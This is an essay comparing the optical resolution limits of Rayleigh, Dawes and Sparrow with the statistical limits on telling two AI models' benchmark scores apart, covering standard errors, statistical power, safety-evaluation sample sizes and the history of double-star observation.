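# The Rayleigh and Dawes limits as a model for the smallest capability gap an AI evaluation can resolve

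## Two close stars and two close models

The resolving power of a telescope is its ability to show two close stars as two. If two stars are close enough together in the sky, any telescope will show them as a single spot, perhaps a little longer than it is wide, and the observer has to decide whether it is one star or a pair. Astronomers have used conventional thresholds for this decision since the nineteenth century. The best known are the Dawes limit and the Rayleigh criterion, which both depend on the width of the lens or mirror that gathers the light.

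People who test AI models face a decision that looks similar. A leaderboard, a table that ranks models by their test scores, gives one model 78.3% and another 77.5%. Kotawala (2026) opens *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* with these two scores and remarks that the 0.8-point gap turns into "headlines and product decisions". The gap alone is not enough statistical support for the claim that the first model is really better, because another set of questions of the same kind might have put the second model ahead.

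The size and noise of a benchmark may set the smallest capability gap (the true difference in ability between two models) worth reporting, much as the width of a telescope's lens limits the smallest angle it can resolve between two stars. To "resolve" here means to tell reliably that two things differ, by a rule stated beforehand. In the proposed correspondence, the capability gap stands for the angle between the stars, the number of test questions for the width of the lens, and chance error in the scores for the blur around each star. A longer test would then resolve a smaller gap, as a wider lens resolves a smaller angle.

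### Diffraction and aperture

A star is so far away that it is effectively a point of light. Its image in a telescope is wider than a point because light travels as a wave, and the telescope admits only part of that wave through its opening, whose diameter is called the aperture. At the centre of the image, light from all parts of the opening arrives in step and adds up to a bright peak. Slightly to one side, light from one edge of the opening travels farther than light from the other, so the waves fall out of step and partly cancel. At a certain distance from the centre, they cancel completely and leave a dark ring.

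This spreading is diffraction. Swinburne University of Technology's *Rayleigh Criterion* explains that a circular aperture turns a star into a disk with several very faint rings around it. The disk is called the Airy disk, and the whole blurred pattern an instrument makes of one point of light is the instrument's point spread function.

A wider aperture makes a smaller disk. When the edges of the opening are farther apart, the light from them falls out of step at a smaller angle, so doubling the aperture halves the disk's diameter. A stronger eyepiece does not help, because it enlarges the blur along with the stars. Better polishing helps only up to a point. Flaws in the glass and unsteady air make images worse, but a perfect telescope in empty space would still show disks.

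Two stars far apart appear as two separate disks. As the angle between them shrinks, the disks overlap, first with a visible dip in brightness between the peaks and then with none. The change is gradual, so someone has to choose when the pair no longer counts as resolved.

### Scores and chance error

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Its simplest score is the proportion correct, so a model that gets 400 of 500 questions right scores 80%.

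The score contains error even though the marking is exact and the count is right, because the 500 questions stand in for a much larger body of questions that the test's designers could have asked. Another 500 from that body might have given 391 right answers, or 408. If only the original 500 mattered, there would be no error. As Kotawala says, the gap on exactly those items is a fixed quantity, with nothing to test. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, says that an evaluation is an experiment and its score a noisy estimate, although researchers have mostly reported the score as if it were an exact measurement.

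Scores also vary by chance because most language models generate text partly at random. The same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. According to *evalci*, the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

Very short tests make the problem easy to see. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) examines a 2020 contest in which programs had to detect words whose meaning had changed over time. The English part had 37 words, so a difference of four words can look like a wide lead. A program with 20 right scores 54%, and one with 24 right scores 65%.

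The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a model that answers a proportion p of n independently drawn questions correctly, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. Roughly two tests in three would land within 1.8 points of the model's true rate, and about nineteen in twenty within 3.5 points. For the program that scored 54% on 37 words, the standard error is about 8 points.

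The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The error of 1.8 points on 500 questions falls to 0.9 on 2,000. Current benchmarks vary widely in length. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine evaluations, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 66 tasks, HLE-Diamond with 1,000 questions and AA-Omniscience with 3,000. A model that got 80% right in a single pass would have a standard error of about 4.9 points on 66 tasks, 1.3 points on 1,000 questions and 0.7 on 3,000.

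The gap between two models' scores carries the error of both. If the two models on Kotawala's leaderboard had each answered a different set of 1,000 questions, with one getting 783 right and the other 775, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, more than twice the 0.8-point gap. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that error, often substantially, because neither model can get an easier set. Even so, *evalci* warns that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise.

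### False alarms and misses

Deciding when to call two models different requires a rule as well as a standard error. With any rule, evaluators can report a difference that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Astronomers can likewise record a single star as double or overlook a faint companion.

The significance level, written α, is the accepted chance of a false alarm. Power, written 1 − β, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Kotawala uses the customary values of 0.05 and 0.8. With these values, the rule would detect a difference one time in twenty if the models were equal, and four times in five if they differed by the stated amount. On a test of fixed length, lowering the chance of a false alarm raises the chance of missing a real difference, but adding questions can reduce both.

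Statistical power is defined only for a difference of a stated size. A test may be almost certain to detect a 10-point gap but almost useless for a 1-point gap. Power can be low in safety tests when the behaviour in question is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts with one that does so half as often. HarmBench, a widely cited set of 400 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, has 18.7% power to detect that difference. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model, even with a one-sided test. The paper notes that HarmBench may still be long enough to put an upper limit on one model's harm rate, which is easier than comparing two models.

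The number of questions, the noise, the significance level and the power together determine the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true score gap that a test will reliably find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this an experiment's "resolution", borrowing the term from optics. Some benchmark designers now publish the figure. *PolyRoute* (2026) presents a test of routing decisions in twelve languages with 322 items. At a significance level of 0.01 and 80% power, its minimum detectable difference among the top five fine-tuned systems is 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap between any two of them, 2.8 points.

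### Two or one, how far apart, and which is ahead

Reports of a close result often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

An observer who sees an elongated spot through a telescope must decide whether it is one star or two. The equivalent question for two models is whether they differ at all, and the gap between their total scores can be a poor guide. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. A compressed model stores its internal numbers less precisely, so it needs less memory and costs less to run. The two scores were identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Their gains and losses had cancelled in the total, while the item-by-item answers showed that the models were not interchangeable.

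Singh and Kotawala both warn against the reverse mistake of treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. With few enough questions, a test can't detect any difference, so an "unresolved" result reflects the test more than the models.

Astronomers measure the separation between two stars as an angle, and testers measure the separation between two models as a score gap. Either figure needs a range. In one experiment, Singh compared two versions of the same model, compressed with the common methods GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 mathematics questions. The AWQ version scored 0.58 points lower, with a 95% interval from 2.24 points lower to 1.34 points higher, so the data were consistent with a modest loss, a small gain or no difference.

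A ranking shows only which model is ahead, and that order can easily reverse when the gap is small. GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text to adjust the compressed model. When Singh changed only that sample, the order of the two methods reversed in 5 of 8 test cases. Rankings based on human votes have the same problem. Arena is a site where people choose between answers from anonymous models. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, the models ranked seventh to tenth there were within 2 rating points of one another. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the ranking, treats gaps inside the margin of error as ties, although it still lists these four models in separate places.

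### Where small gaps matter

A telescope easily splits a wide pair of stars, and almost any benchmark separates a strong model from a weak one. A threshold is needed for close pairs, which are harder to separate and which several kinds of decision depend on.

Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.97% in early October 2026. Sonnet cost $21.34 per test and Opus $32.14. A buyer choosing between them would probably take the cheaper model whether or not the 0.07-point gap was real. If the scores had been reversed, a buyer who trusted the ranking would have paid about 50% more for a lead that might be noise. For such cases, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sensibly recommends planning the test around the smallest change that would alter the decision, not the difference one hopes to report.

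When developers update or compress a model, they hope to find no loss, and a short test favors that result because it can miss a small loss. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated in advance how large a loss would still count as equivalent. In the comparison of GPTQ and AWQ, the two versions disagreed often enough that certifying them as equal to within 2 points would take about 2,730 questions, and the test had 1,000.

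The same reasoning now applies to safety rules. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code under the AI Act for providers of general-purpose AI. The European Commission describes its safety provisions as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under Appendix 2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, its scores on the relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, "within a negligible margin of error". A model that qualifies is exempt from evaluation by independent outside experts.

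A provider can thus gain from failing to find a difference, and a small, noisy test is the most likely to miss one. As safeguards, the code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and other uncertainty, and its glossary lists large enough samples and the measurement of statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. But Appendix 2 gives no number for either the negligible margin or the safety margin, so the provider has to work out how small a difference its benchmarks can resolve.

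In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies slow the most advanced development by adopting common limits on capability. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The limits would be based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and on other measurements. Whatever the measure, a company close to a limit would have to distinguish a model just below the limit from one just above it.

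## 1834 to 1916: how the threshold for double stars was set

Observers knew that larger telescopes show smaller star disks before anyone could calculate a disk's size. In *Investigations in Optics, with special reference to the Spectroscope* (1879), the English physicist Lord Rayleigh credits William Herschel with this observation and Joseph von Fraunhofer with the law, stated in 1823, that a disk's width varies inversely with the aperture. The law gave only relative sizes, so an observer could not use it to work out which double stars a given lens would split. In 1834 the astronomer George Biddell Airy calculated the whole pattern of light that a round lens forms from a star, and his paper appeared in 1835.

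### The Airy pattern

Imagine a round opening of diameter D, divided into narrow parallel strips. In a direction tilted by a small angle θ from straight ahead, light from a strip at distance y from the middle travels a path that is longer or shorter by y sin θ. A difference of half a wavelength puts it exactly out of step with light from the middle, and a difference of a whole wavelength λ brings it back into step. Each strip contributes in proportion to its length, which is 2√(a² − y²) for an opening of radius a = D/2. Adding up the strips gives the height of the combined wave:

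A(θ) = ∫ 2√(a² − y²) cos(2πy sin θ/λ) dy, from y = −a to y = a

= πa² × 2J₁(x)/x, where x = πD sin θ/λ

J₁ is a Bessel function, a wavy curve like a sine whose swings shrink as x grows. Brightness is the square of the wave's height, so the pattern, in the form that Swinburne University gives, is

I(θ) = I(0) [2J₁(x)/x]²

At the centre, x is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the brightness is at its peak. J₁ first returns to zero at x = 3.8317, so the first dark ring lies where πD sin θ/λ = 3.8317. Solving for sin θ gives sin θ ≈ 1.22 λ/D. For angles this small, sin θ is practically equal to θ in radians.

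The factor 1.22 comes from the opening's round shape. A rectangular slit of width D can be divided into thin parallel strips of equal length. At θ = λ/D, the path difference across the slit is one wavelength, so light from each strip in one half cancels light from the strip half a slit-width away, producing the first dark line. In a round opening, the strips near the middle are longer than those near the edge, so, as Rayleigh explains, the cancellation at λ/D is incomplete. The first dark ring lies 22% farther out.

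About 84% of the light falls inside that ring. The first bright ring outside it peaks at about 1/57 of the brightness at the centre.

The light in a star's disk fades smoothly towards the dark ring around it, so the eye loses sight of the light before it reaches the ring. Airy calculated that if an observer loses sight of a faint star's light below half its central brightness, the visible disk reaches only about 42% of the way to the ring. If the observer can follow a bright star's light down to a tenth of its central brightness, the disk reaches about 71% of the way. The brighter of two stars therefore looks wider in the same telescope, even though their blurs have the same shape. Any threshold based on what people see has to state how bright the stars are.

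### Dawes and the one-inch constant

The English clergyman William Rutter Dawes set his threshold by observation. In the early 1830s he compared several telescopes of different apertures and confirmed that star disks shrink in proportion as the aperture grows. He then tested many apertures on "a vast number of double stars", as he wrote in *Catalogue of Micrometrical Measurements of Double Stars* (1867). He chose pairs whose separations seemed well established and unlikely to change quickly, and looked for the closest pair each aperture could split.

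His result was a single constant. In moderately favourable air, an aperture of one inch just separates two stars of the sixth magnitude that are 4.56 arcseconds apart. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. Magnitude is the astronomers' scale of brightness, on which larger numbers mean fainter stars and each step is a factor of about 2.5. Sixth-magnitude stars are close to the faintest that the naked eye can see. For other apertures, Dawes divided:

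least separation in arcseconds = 4.56/D, with D in inches (or 116/D, with D in millimetres)

Dawes printed a table of these values for apertures from 1 inch to 30 inches, with a limit of 0.152 arcseconds at 30 inches. He calculated the entries from the constant. The largest of his own lenses that he describes there was a little over eight inches across, so the figures for the largest telescopes were probably extrapolations. The constant relied on one very experienced observer's judgement of when two stars were "just separate", and Dawes does not list the pairs he based it on or say how often he mistook a single star for a double one.

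Dawes found that brightness affected how easily double stars could be split, but far less than one would suppose. He expected readers to object that bright stars have larger disks and so must be harder to split. But bright stars tolerate higher magnification, and he said their disks do not grow in proportion to it. He thought stars of all magnitudes were about equally separable in air steady enough for high power. Later observers disagreed with him about faint stars.

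Dawes also found that the quality of the lens mattered less than he had expected. Nearly forty years earlier, he had owned an excellent telescope with a 1.6-inch aperture and a very poor one with a 2.75-inch aperture. When he covered the outer part of the poor lens to leave 1.6 inches, the double star Castor looked almost the same in both telescopes. With the poor lens fully uncovered, the star disks shrank so much that it performed much better than the good one. He also compared the telescopes at the same magnification on Epsilon Lyrae, which consists of two close pairs. The good telescope just separated one pair and showed the other in close contact, while the poor one split both widely. The flaws in the larger lens scattered light around bright stars without much enlarging the disks. Dawes concluded that splitting close doubles was a poor test of a telescope's quality.

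A larger aperture did not always help. With a 3.8-inch telescope, Dawes once saw the faint companion of Zeta Herculis, usually in loose contact with the bright star and just separate from it at the best moments. The first bright ring passed just outside the companion. Sir James South had been unable to see the companion with an excellent five-inch telescope at magnifications up to 787. Dawes reasoned that the ring is smaller and brighter in a five-inch telescope, so it would run through the companion, which would then look like a brighter stretch of the ring.

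The Airy formula supports him. The first bright ring peaks at about 1.64 λ/D from the star. For green light of 550 nanometres (billionths of a metre), that is 1.9 arcseconds in a 3.8-inch telescope and 1.5 in a five-inch. The companion was between one and two arcseconds from the star, so the larger lens moved the ring inwards, almost onto the companion. Rayleigh later called such cases a few exceptions to the general advantage of a large aperture.

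Dawes admits that many of his early separations were too large, and he gives two reasons. When he laid the thread of his micrometer, the measuring device at the eyepiece, across a star, the disk seemed to swell on either side of the thread. This closed the gap between two near stars, so he set the threads too far apart. The bigger cause was that he treated measures published in 1824 and 1826 as a standard that his own should match. "I tried to accustom my eye to the largest measures it could endure", he writes. He began to doubt the published measures when a different method put the stars of one pair more than an arcsecond closer together than they had.

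Dawes's admission that some of his measured separations were too large matters for his constant, 4.56, because he needed reliable separations for the pairs he used to test his apertures. Overestimating a pair's separation would make the telescope that split it seem weaker than it was. He does not say whether he used any of the inflated measures to derive the constant.

### Rayleigh's convenient rule

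Rayleigh arrived at his rule while studying spectroscopes. A spectroscope spreads light into its colours, and a glowing gas then shows up as a set of bright lines, each a single wavelength. Some of these lines are close pairs, so a physicist with a spectroscope has much the same difficulty as an astronomer with a double star. The blur is simpler, however, because prisms and gratings usually limit the beam to a rectangle. Its pattern is

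I(u) = (sin u/u)², where u = πDθ/λ

The first dark line falls at u = π, or θ = λ/D. Rayleigh considered two equally bright lines with that separation, so that the peak of each sits on the first dark line of the other. The brightness at either peak is 1, because the other line adds nothing there. Halfway between the peaks, u is π/2 for both lines, and each contributes (2/π)² = 0.405. The total there is 8/π², or 0.81, which is 19% dimmer than the peaks.

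Rayleigh judged this to be about the closest separation at which there could be "any decided appearance of resolution". He calculated that at one and a half times this separation, the brightness midway between the lines falls to 0.18, against 1.045 at the lines, which he thought more than enough to resolve them. At twice the separation, a completely black line divides the pair.

Rayleigh called the rule convenient because it was simple, and accurate enough given "the necessary uncertainty as to what exactly is meant by resolution". He did not claim that 19% marked a boundary in nature, and he added that satisfactory resolution might in practice need somewhat better conditions.

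Rayleigh's own experiment also gave him no reason to think that his threshold was too cautious. The yellow light of sodium consists of two lines whose wavelengths differ by about one part in a thousand. The rule predicts that a grating, a plate ruled with fine parallel grooves, needs about 1,000 grooves to separate them in its first spectrum. He needed 1,130. A difference of 13% is good agreement for such a simple rule, and imperfections in the grating may partly explain it.

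Rayleigh also showed that an observer can deepen the dip without widening the opening. Covering the middle sixth of a slit narrows the blur's central band. By his figures, the midpoint of the same close pair then falls from 0.81 to about 0.62 of the brightness at the lines. He tried two arrangements of this kind on the sodium pair and saw a clear improvement with both. However, covering the middle also brightens the band on either side of each line, from under 5% of the peak to 19%. That would matter little for two lines of equal brightness, but it could hide a faint neighbour.

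For telescopes, Rayleigh gave the angular radius of the central disk as 1.2197 λ/D. He said only that two stars would certainly appear resolved at a separation of twice that, where their disks just touch. The familiar Rayleigh criterion applies his rule for spectral lines to stars, so two equally bright stars count as resolved when the peak of one image falls on the first dark ring of the other, at 1.22 λ/D.

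Even when the peak of one image falls on the first dark ring of the other, the brightness midway between them depends on the shape of the opening. For a round lens, each star contributes [2J₁(1.916)/1.916]² = 0.367 of its peak brightness at the midpoint, for a total of 0.735. The website *Telescope resolution* gives the same figure. The dip is about 26% for two stars in a telescope, compared with 19% for two lines in a spectroscope. Some writers quote a midpoint brightness of 0.81 for telescopes, but that is the spectroscope figure.

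### Sparrow's artificial doublets

By 1916 many physicists treated Rayleigh's separation as the real limit of vision. In *On Spectroscopic Resolving Power*, Sparrow (1916) thought the evidence for this view was small and inconclusive. He pointed out that Rayleigh had offered the rule as a way to compare the merit of instruments, a more modest purpose than measuring where resolution ends.

Even as an index, the rule worked well only for instruments with the same pattern of blur, because otherwise an arbitrary choice of threshold could decide which instrument ranked higher. Suppose that a grating and a Fabry–Perot interferometer, which separates wavelengths by reflecting light back and forth between two parallel plates, have equal resolving power when the rule requires the brightness midway between two lines to be 81% of the peak. The interferometer would rank higher if physicists had chosen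 90% instead, and the grating would if they had chosen 70%.

Sparrow wanted to find out what people could actually see, so he made artificial pairs of spectral lines. He calculated the brightness across a close pair, drew the curve on black paper and cut out the area beneath it. He put the paper in front of an evenly lit background and viewed it through a cylindrical lens, which spread the light in one direction only. The image was bright where the hole was tall and dim where it was short, so it looked like a pair of lines with exactly the separation and brightness he had chosen. He made about a hundred of these screens, photographed them and examined them by eye.

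At Rayleigh's separation the pairs were plainly double, and Sparrow thought most spectroscopists would even call the gap measurable. As he moved the lines closer, the dip between them became shallower and then disappeared, leaving a flat top, but the pair still looked double. Sparrow attributed this to contrast at the edges, which made the eye supply a dark middle "where none exists". When he moved the lines very slightly closer still, the top became rounded and the pair no longer looked double.

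He therefore proposed the separation at which the dip disappears as the limit of resolution. At that separation, the second derivative of the combined brightness is zero at the midpoint, which changes from a minimum to a maximum as the lines move closer together. For two equal lines with the slit pattern, the limit is 2.606 on the scale where Rayleigh's separation is π, or 3.142.

Sparrow states the gain in resolving power over Rayleigh's rule as about 26%, but his own numbers give about 21% (3.142/2.606 = 1.206). The higher figure seems to be a slip.

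Sparrow had expected theory to give no guidance on unequal lines, because their combined curve may have no dip. But the limit stayed about the same until one line was roughly three to five times as bright as the other (10 to 2 in the text, 10 to 3 in the summary). Beyond that, the brighter line's side bands confused the image. Sparrow conceded that in unequal pairs one observer might see two lines where another saw a single line shaded on one side, but the limits that different observers gave varied by only a small percentage.

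Sparrow's test was the most controlled of the early ones, because he knew the true separation of every pair. But he doesn't report how many answers were right or wrong, or any trial in which observers had to tell a close pair from a single broad line. The friends and colleagues who checked his observations may have known what they were supposed to see.

He also confined the result to slits. He wrote that for openings of other shapes there was no prior reason to expect the limit to fall where the dip vanishes, and he did not pursue the question. Later writers applied the result to round lenses, and Swinburne University now describes it as a limit for two stars. In a round lens the dip vanishes at about 0.95 λ/D, a 29% gain over Rayleigh's 1.22 λ/D.

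Ernst Abbe, Arthur Schuster and William Houston proposed further criteria. Chen and Moitra (2020), in *Algorithmic Foundations for the Diffraction Limit*, note that the preferred criterion varies between fields, and describe the arguments for all the criteria as heuristic.

### One telescope under three rules

The rules give different separations for a telescope with an aperture of 100 millimetres, about four inches. For green light at 550 nanometres, λ/D is 0.00055/100 = 0.0000055 radians, or 1.13 arcseconds at 206,265 arcseconds per radian. Multiplying by 1.22 gives a Rayleigh separation of 1.38 arcseconds, roughly the angle between two candles one centimetre apart and 1.5 kilometres away. Dawes's formula gives 116/100 = 1.16 arcseconds. The table gives the brightness at each separation, with the peak of a single star set to 1.

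| Rule | Separation | In units of λ/D | Brightness at the midpoint | Brightness at the peaks | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh | 1.38″ | 1.22 | 0.735 | 1.000 | 26% |
| Dawes | 1.16″ | 1.02 | 1.013 | 1.045 | 3% |
| Sparrow | 1.07″ | 0.95 | 1.12 | 1.12 | none |

The peaks rise above 1 at the two closer separations because each star adds some of its light to the other's peak.

Published figures for the dip at Dawes's separation disagree, partly because people define it differently. *Telescope resolution* gives a contrast of 1.5%, which is the difference between the peak and midpoint brightness divided by their sum. The 3% in the table describes the same curve but divides the difference by the peak alone.

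Wavelength makes a much larger difference. Dawes's formula contains no wavelength because he worked with unfiltered starlight, but the width of the blur depends on it, so a dip quoted for the Dawes limit means little without a wavelength. At 500 nanometres, in blue-green light, the Dawes separation is 1.12 λ/D and the dip is about 14%. In blue light at 460 nanometres, the Dawes and Rayleigh separations coincide, as UNLV's *Varying separation of Airy diffraction patterns* shows, and the dip is 26%. In orange light, at about 590 nanometres, there is no dip.

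A star emits light of many colours, and the eye is most sensitive between 500 and 555 nanometres, depending on the light level, so the dip in brightness between the two stars in Dawes's pairs was probably between 3% and 14%. According to *Telescope resolution*, people can detect a contrast of about 1% under ideal conditions but need about 5% at a telescope. This would explain why many observers fail to reach the Dawes limit even with good instruments. Widening the separation from 1.02 to 1.09 λ/D would give them the 5%.

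### Fainter and unequal pairs

All three rules describe two equally bright points of light on a dark background, and the limits are different for other objects. For example, the Cassini Division, the dark gap in Saturn's rings, is about 0.5 arcseconds wide. According to Astronomics, a telescope retailer, its discoverer used a 2.5-inch telescope, which has a Dawes limit of 1.8 arcseconds.

Double stars are easier to resolve when both stars are equally bright. If they differ by one magnitude, the brighter star is 2.5 times as bright as the other. At the Rayleigh separation in a round lens, the light between them then falls only about 3% below the fainter star's peak, the same dip that an equal pair shows at the Dawes limit. At the Dawes separation, the unequal pair shows no dip, and the observer can judge only by the shape of the spot.

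In 1914 the astronomer Thomas Lewis compared Dawes's constant with what observers had achieved. He collected the most difficult double stars they had discovered or measured with telescopes of 4 to 36 inches. For each observer and telescope, he averaged the separations of about five of the closest pairs, sorted by brightness. Cohen (2001), in *Astronomy From Å to ZZ*, reproduces the constants that Lewis proposed in place of 4.56. The last column below shows the limits they give for the 100-millimetre telescope.

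| Type of pair | Mean magnitudes | Constant (arcseconds × inches) | Limit at 100 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, bright | 5.7 and 6.4 | 4.8 | 1.2″ |
| Equal, faint | 8.5 and 9.1 | 8.5 | 2.2″ |
| Unequal | 6.2 and 9.5 | 16.5 | 4.2″ |
| Very unequal | 4.7 and 10.4 | 36.0 | 9.1″ |

Lewis's figure is only 5% higher than Dawes's for pairs like those Dawes had in mind, but almost eight times as high for very unequal pairs.

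The Airy pattern explains much of the increase. The first bright ring around a star is 1/57 as bright as the centre of the star's image, so a companion 4.4 magnitudes fainter than the star is only as bright as the ring. Lewis's very unequal stars differ by 5.7 magnitudes, which makes the brighter one about 190 times as bright. Its companion is fainter than the first ring, so an observer can pick it out only well away from the glare.

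Sparrow's finding that unequal lines have about the same limit as equal ones doesn't contradict this, because his intensity ratios went up to only about five to one. The stars in Lewis's two unequal groups differed in brightness by factors of about 20 and 190.

The figure for faint equal pairs conflicts more directly with Dawes's view that brightness hardly mattered. Robert Aitken, who searched for double stars at the Lick Observatory in California, repeated the exercise for its 36-inch telescope, using 29 of the closest equal pairs discovered by three observers. *The Binary Stars* (Aitken, 1918) reports a constant of 6.1 for faint pairs, well below Lewis's 8.5, and a much smaller gap between bright and faint pairs. A large lens collects more light from a faint star, which probably explains part of the difference. Dawes's argument that observers can raise the magnification depends on having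 light to spare, and with very few photons the image itself becomes uncertain.

Lewis and Aitken based their constants on the closest successes in the records, not on a designed test. The constants therefore depend on which pairs the observers happened to look for, and don't account for failures. Lewis warned that his table did not necessarily represent the best that a telescope could do.

The Lick observers found doubles closer than any of the three rules allowed. For the 36-inch telescope at 550 nanometres, the Rayleigh separation is 0.14 arcseconds, and the dip in brightness between the two stars vanishes at about 0.12. Aitken and his colleague William Hussey found at least five doubles with it at 0.11 arcseconds or less, the closest at 0.09. With a 12-inch telescope, whose Rayleigh separation is 0.42 arcseconds, they found many pairs that the 36-inch later showed to be only 0.20 to 0.25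 apart. The two stars appeared as a single elongated spot, sometimes with slight notches in its sides. Aitken says that such a pair was not "resolved" by the usual definition, but that an experienced observer might still have no doubt it was double.

This is good evidence because the second telescope confirmed that these elongated spots were pairs, although Aitken doesn't say how many other spots looked elongated in the 12-inch and turned out to be single. In every confirmed pair, the two stars were nearly equal in brightness.

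Seeing that a star is double is easier than measuring the separation. Aitken compared his own measurements of the same stars with a 12-inch and a 36-inch telescope. For 20 close pairs, the average separation was 0.52 arcseconds with the 12-inch and 0.42 with the 36-inch. For 26 wider pairs, the averages were 2.13 and 2.10. The excess in the 12-inch measurements was clear for pairs closer than about twice that telescope's Rayleigh separation and negligible for wider ones. Near the 12-inch's limit, Aitken could still see that the stars were double but overestimated their separations. Another observer's measurements erred in the opposite direction, so no standard correction would have worked for everyone. For good measurements under average good conditions, Aitken advised observers to choose pairs separated by nearly twice the theoretical limit.

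### Turbulent air

The rules also assume steady air. If diffraction were the only limit, a telescope with ten times the aperture could resolve an angle one-tenth as large. But a star's light crosses the atmosphere before it reaches the lens, and shifting patches of warm and cool air bend it by slightly different amounts. Astronomers call the resulting image quality the "seeing".

A small lens may receive a star's light through a single smooth patch of air, in which case the image wanders but stays fairly sharp. A large lens receives light through many patches at once, and the waves from different patches arrive out of step, so they cannot combine into the narrow disk that Airy calculated. A wider lens still makes the image brighter, but the size of the patches limits its sharpness. If the patches are about 11 centimetres across, the blur in green light is about one arcsecond wide in any large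 telescope.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the benefit of aperture runs out. Treat the two blurs as independent, so that the squares of their widths add:

total width ≈ √(diffraction width² + seeing width²)

The width of the Airy disk at half its peak brightness is 1.03 λ/D. With seeing of one arcsecond, the total blur is about 1.5 arcseconds for a 100-millimetre telescope, 1.1 for a 250-millimetre telescope, 1.01 for a one-metre telescope, and almost exactly 1 for a ten-metre telescope. In such seeing, increasing the aperture beyond 250 millimetres improves the resolution by at most about a tenth.

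Cohen puts the usual limit for large telescopes on the ground at between 0.5 and one arcsecond. A ten-inch telescope has a Dawes limit of about 0.5 arcseconds, so he concludes that it will typically split double stars as well as most larger telescopes do. The Orwell Astronomical Society in Ipswich similarly warns that, under typical British skies, the resolving power of its own 258-millimetre telescope may be much worse than the formula suggests.

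Aitken and Hussey found pairs separated by 0.1 arcseconds, so half an arcsecond cannot have been a fixed floor. Seeing varies between sites and from night to night, and an observer at the eyepiece can wait for the air to settle for a moment. Dawes could separate Zeta Herculis from its companion only at such moments. On bad nights, waiting helped little, and higher magnification enlarged the trembling along with the stars. Aitken considered measurements from such nights to be of little value at best and a hindrance at worst.

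Observers could easily have mistaken the effects of air for defects in the lens. Dawes sometimes saw stars as small triangles, especially when the wind was in the east or south-east. One fine evening in 1859, when the American lens maker Alvan Clark was visiting with two excellent lenses, Arcturus looked strongly triangular through the first. Through the second, they saw the triangle again, pointing the same way. Dawes suspected uneven air temperatures inside the telescope tube, though he could not see why an east wind should cause them.

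The Hubble Space Telescope avoids atmospheric distortion because it is in orbit, as the University of Iowa's *Limits of Resolution* notes. Its main mirror is 2.4 metres wide, which gives a Rayleigh separation of 0.058 arcseconds at 550 nanometres. On the ground, in seeing of one arcsecond, the same mirror would produce a blur about seventeen times as wide.

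## 1964 to 2026: resolution becomes a decision under noise

The rules of Rayleigh, Dawes and Sparrow account for the blur's width but not for how much light the observer collects. In his 1964 *Lectures on Physics*, Richard Feynman thought it pedantic to be so precise about resolving power. He wrote that Rayleigh's criterion shows roughly where it becomes hard to tell one star from two, but that someone who measured the brightness across the spot carefully enough could prove there were two stars even when they were closer together. Chen and Moitra quote him alongside the physicist Giuliano Toraldo di Francia, who wrote in 1955 that "mathematics cannot set any lower limit for the distance of two resolvable points."

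The objection is correct, because two identical blurs centred on different points never add up to exactly the shape of one. When the dip between them disappears, the eye loses its best clue, but the combined spot is still slightly wider and flatter than a single star's. An observer who knew the point spread function exactly and measured brightness without error could detect the second star at any separation.

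Even perfect equipment gives measurements with error, because light arrives as photons that land at random places, more often where the pattern is bright. An image is therefore a sample from the pattern. Chen and Moitra illustrate this with simulated photons from two equal sources about one-twelfth of the Rayleigh separation apart. With few photons, the histogram of landing places looks just like that of a single source, but small differences become clear with many more. The random variation in photon counts, called shot noise, sets the resolution limit for an observer who knows the blur.

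### The one-or-two-sources test

The observer has to choose between two hypotheses. Either there is one source at a given point, or there are two sources a distance d apart, each half as bright. The total light is the same in both cases, so the observer can't tell them apart by overall brightness.

A camera divides the image into small bins and counts the photons in each. Suppose that a photon lands in bin i with probability p₀ᵢ if there is one source and p₁ᵢ if there are two. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed counts yᵢ under two sources, divided by their probability under one. Because both hypotheses predict the same total, its logarithm reduces to

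log likelihood ratio = Σ yᵢ log(p₁ᵢ/p₀ᵢ)

A photon in the outer part of the spot, where two sources would send more light, raises the sum, and a photon near the centre lowers it. The observer declares two sources if the sum exceeds a threshold set for an acceptable false-alarm rate. A theorem of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson implies that no other test with the same false-alarm rate will detect the pair more often.

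Kulaitis, Munk and Werner (2021), in *What Is Resolution?*, trace this approach to two papers from 1964. J. L. Harris assumed equal noise across the image and calculated only the chance of a correct decision. Carl Helstrom used photon counts, which are noisier where the image is brighter, and calculated the chances of both false alarms and detections. In 1992 the astronomer Leon Lucy estimated how many photons an image of an unresolved pair of stars must contain before a computer can separate them by removing the blur.

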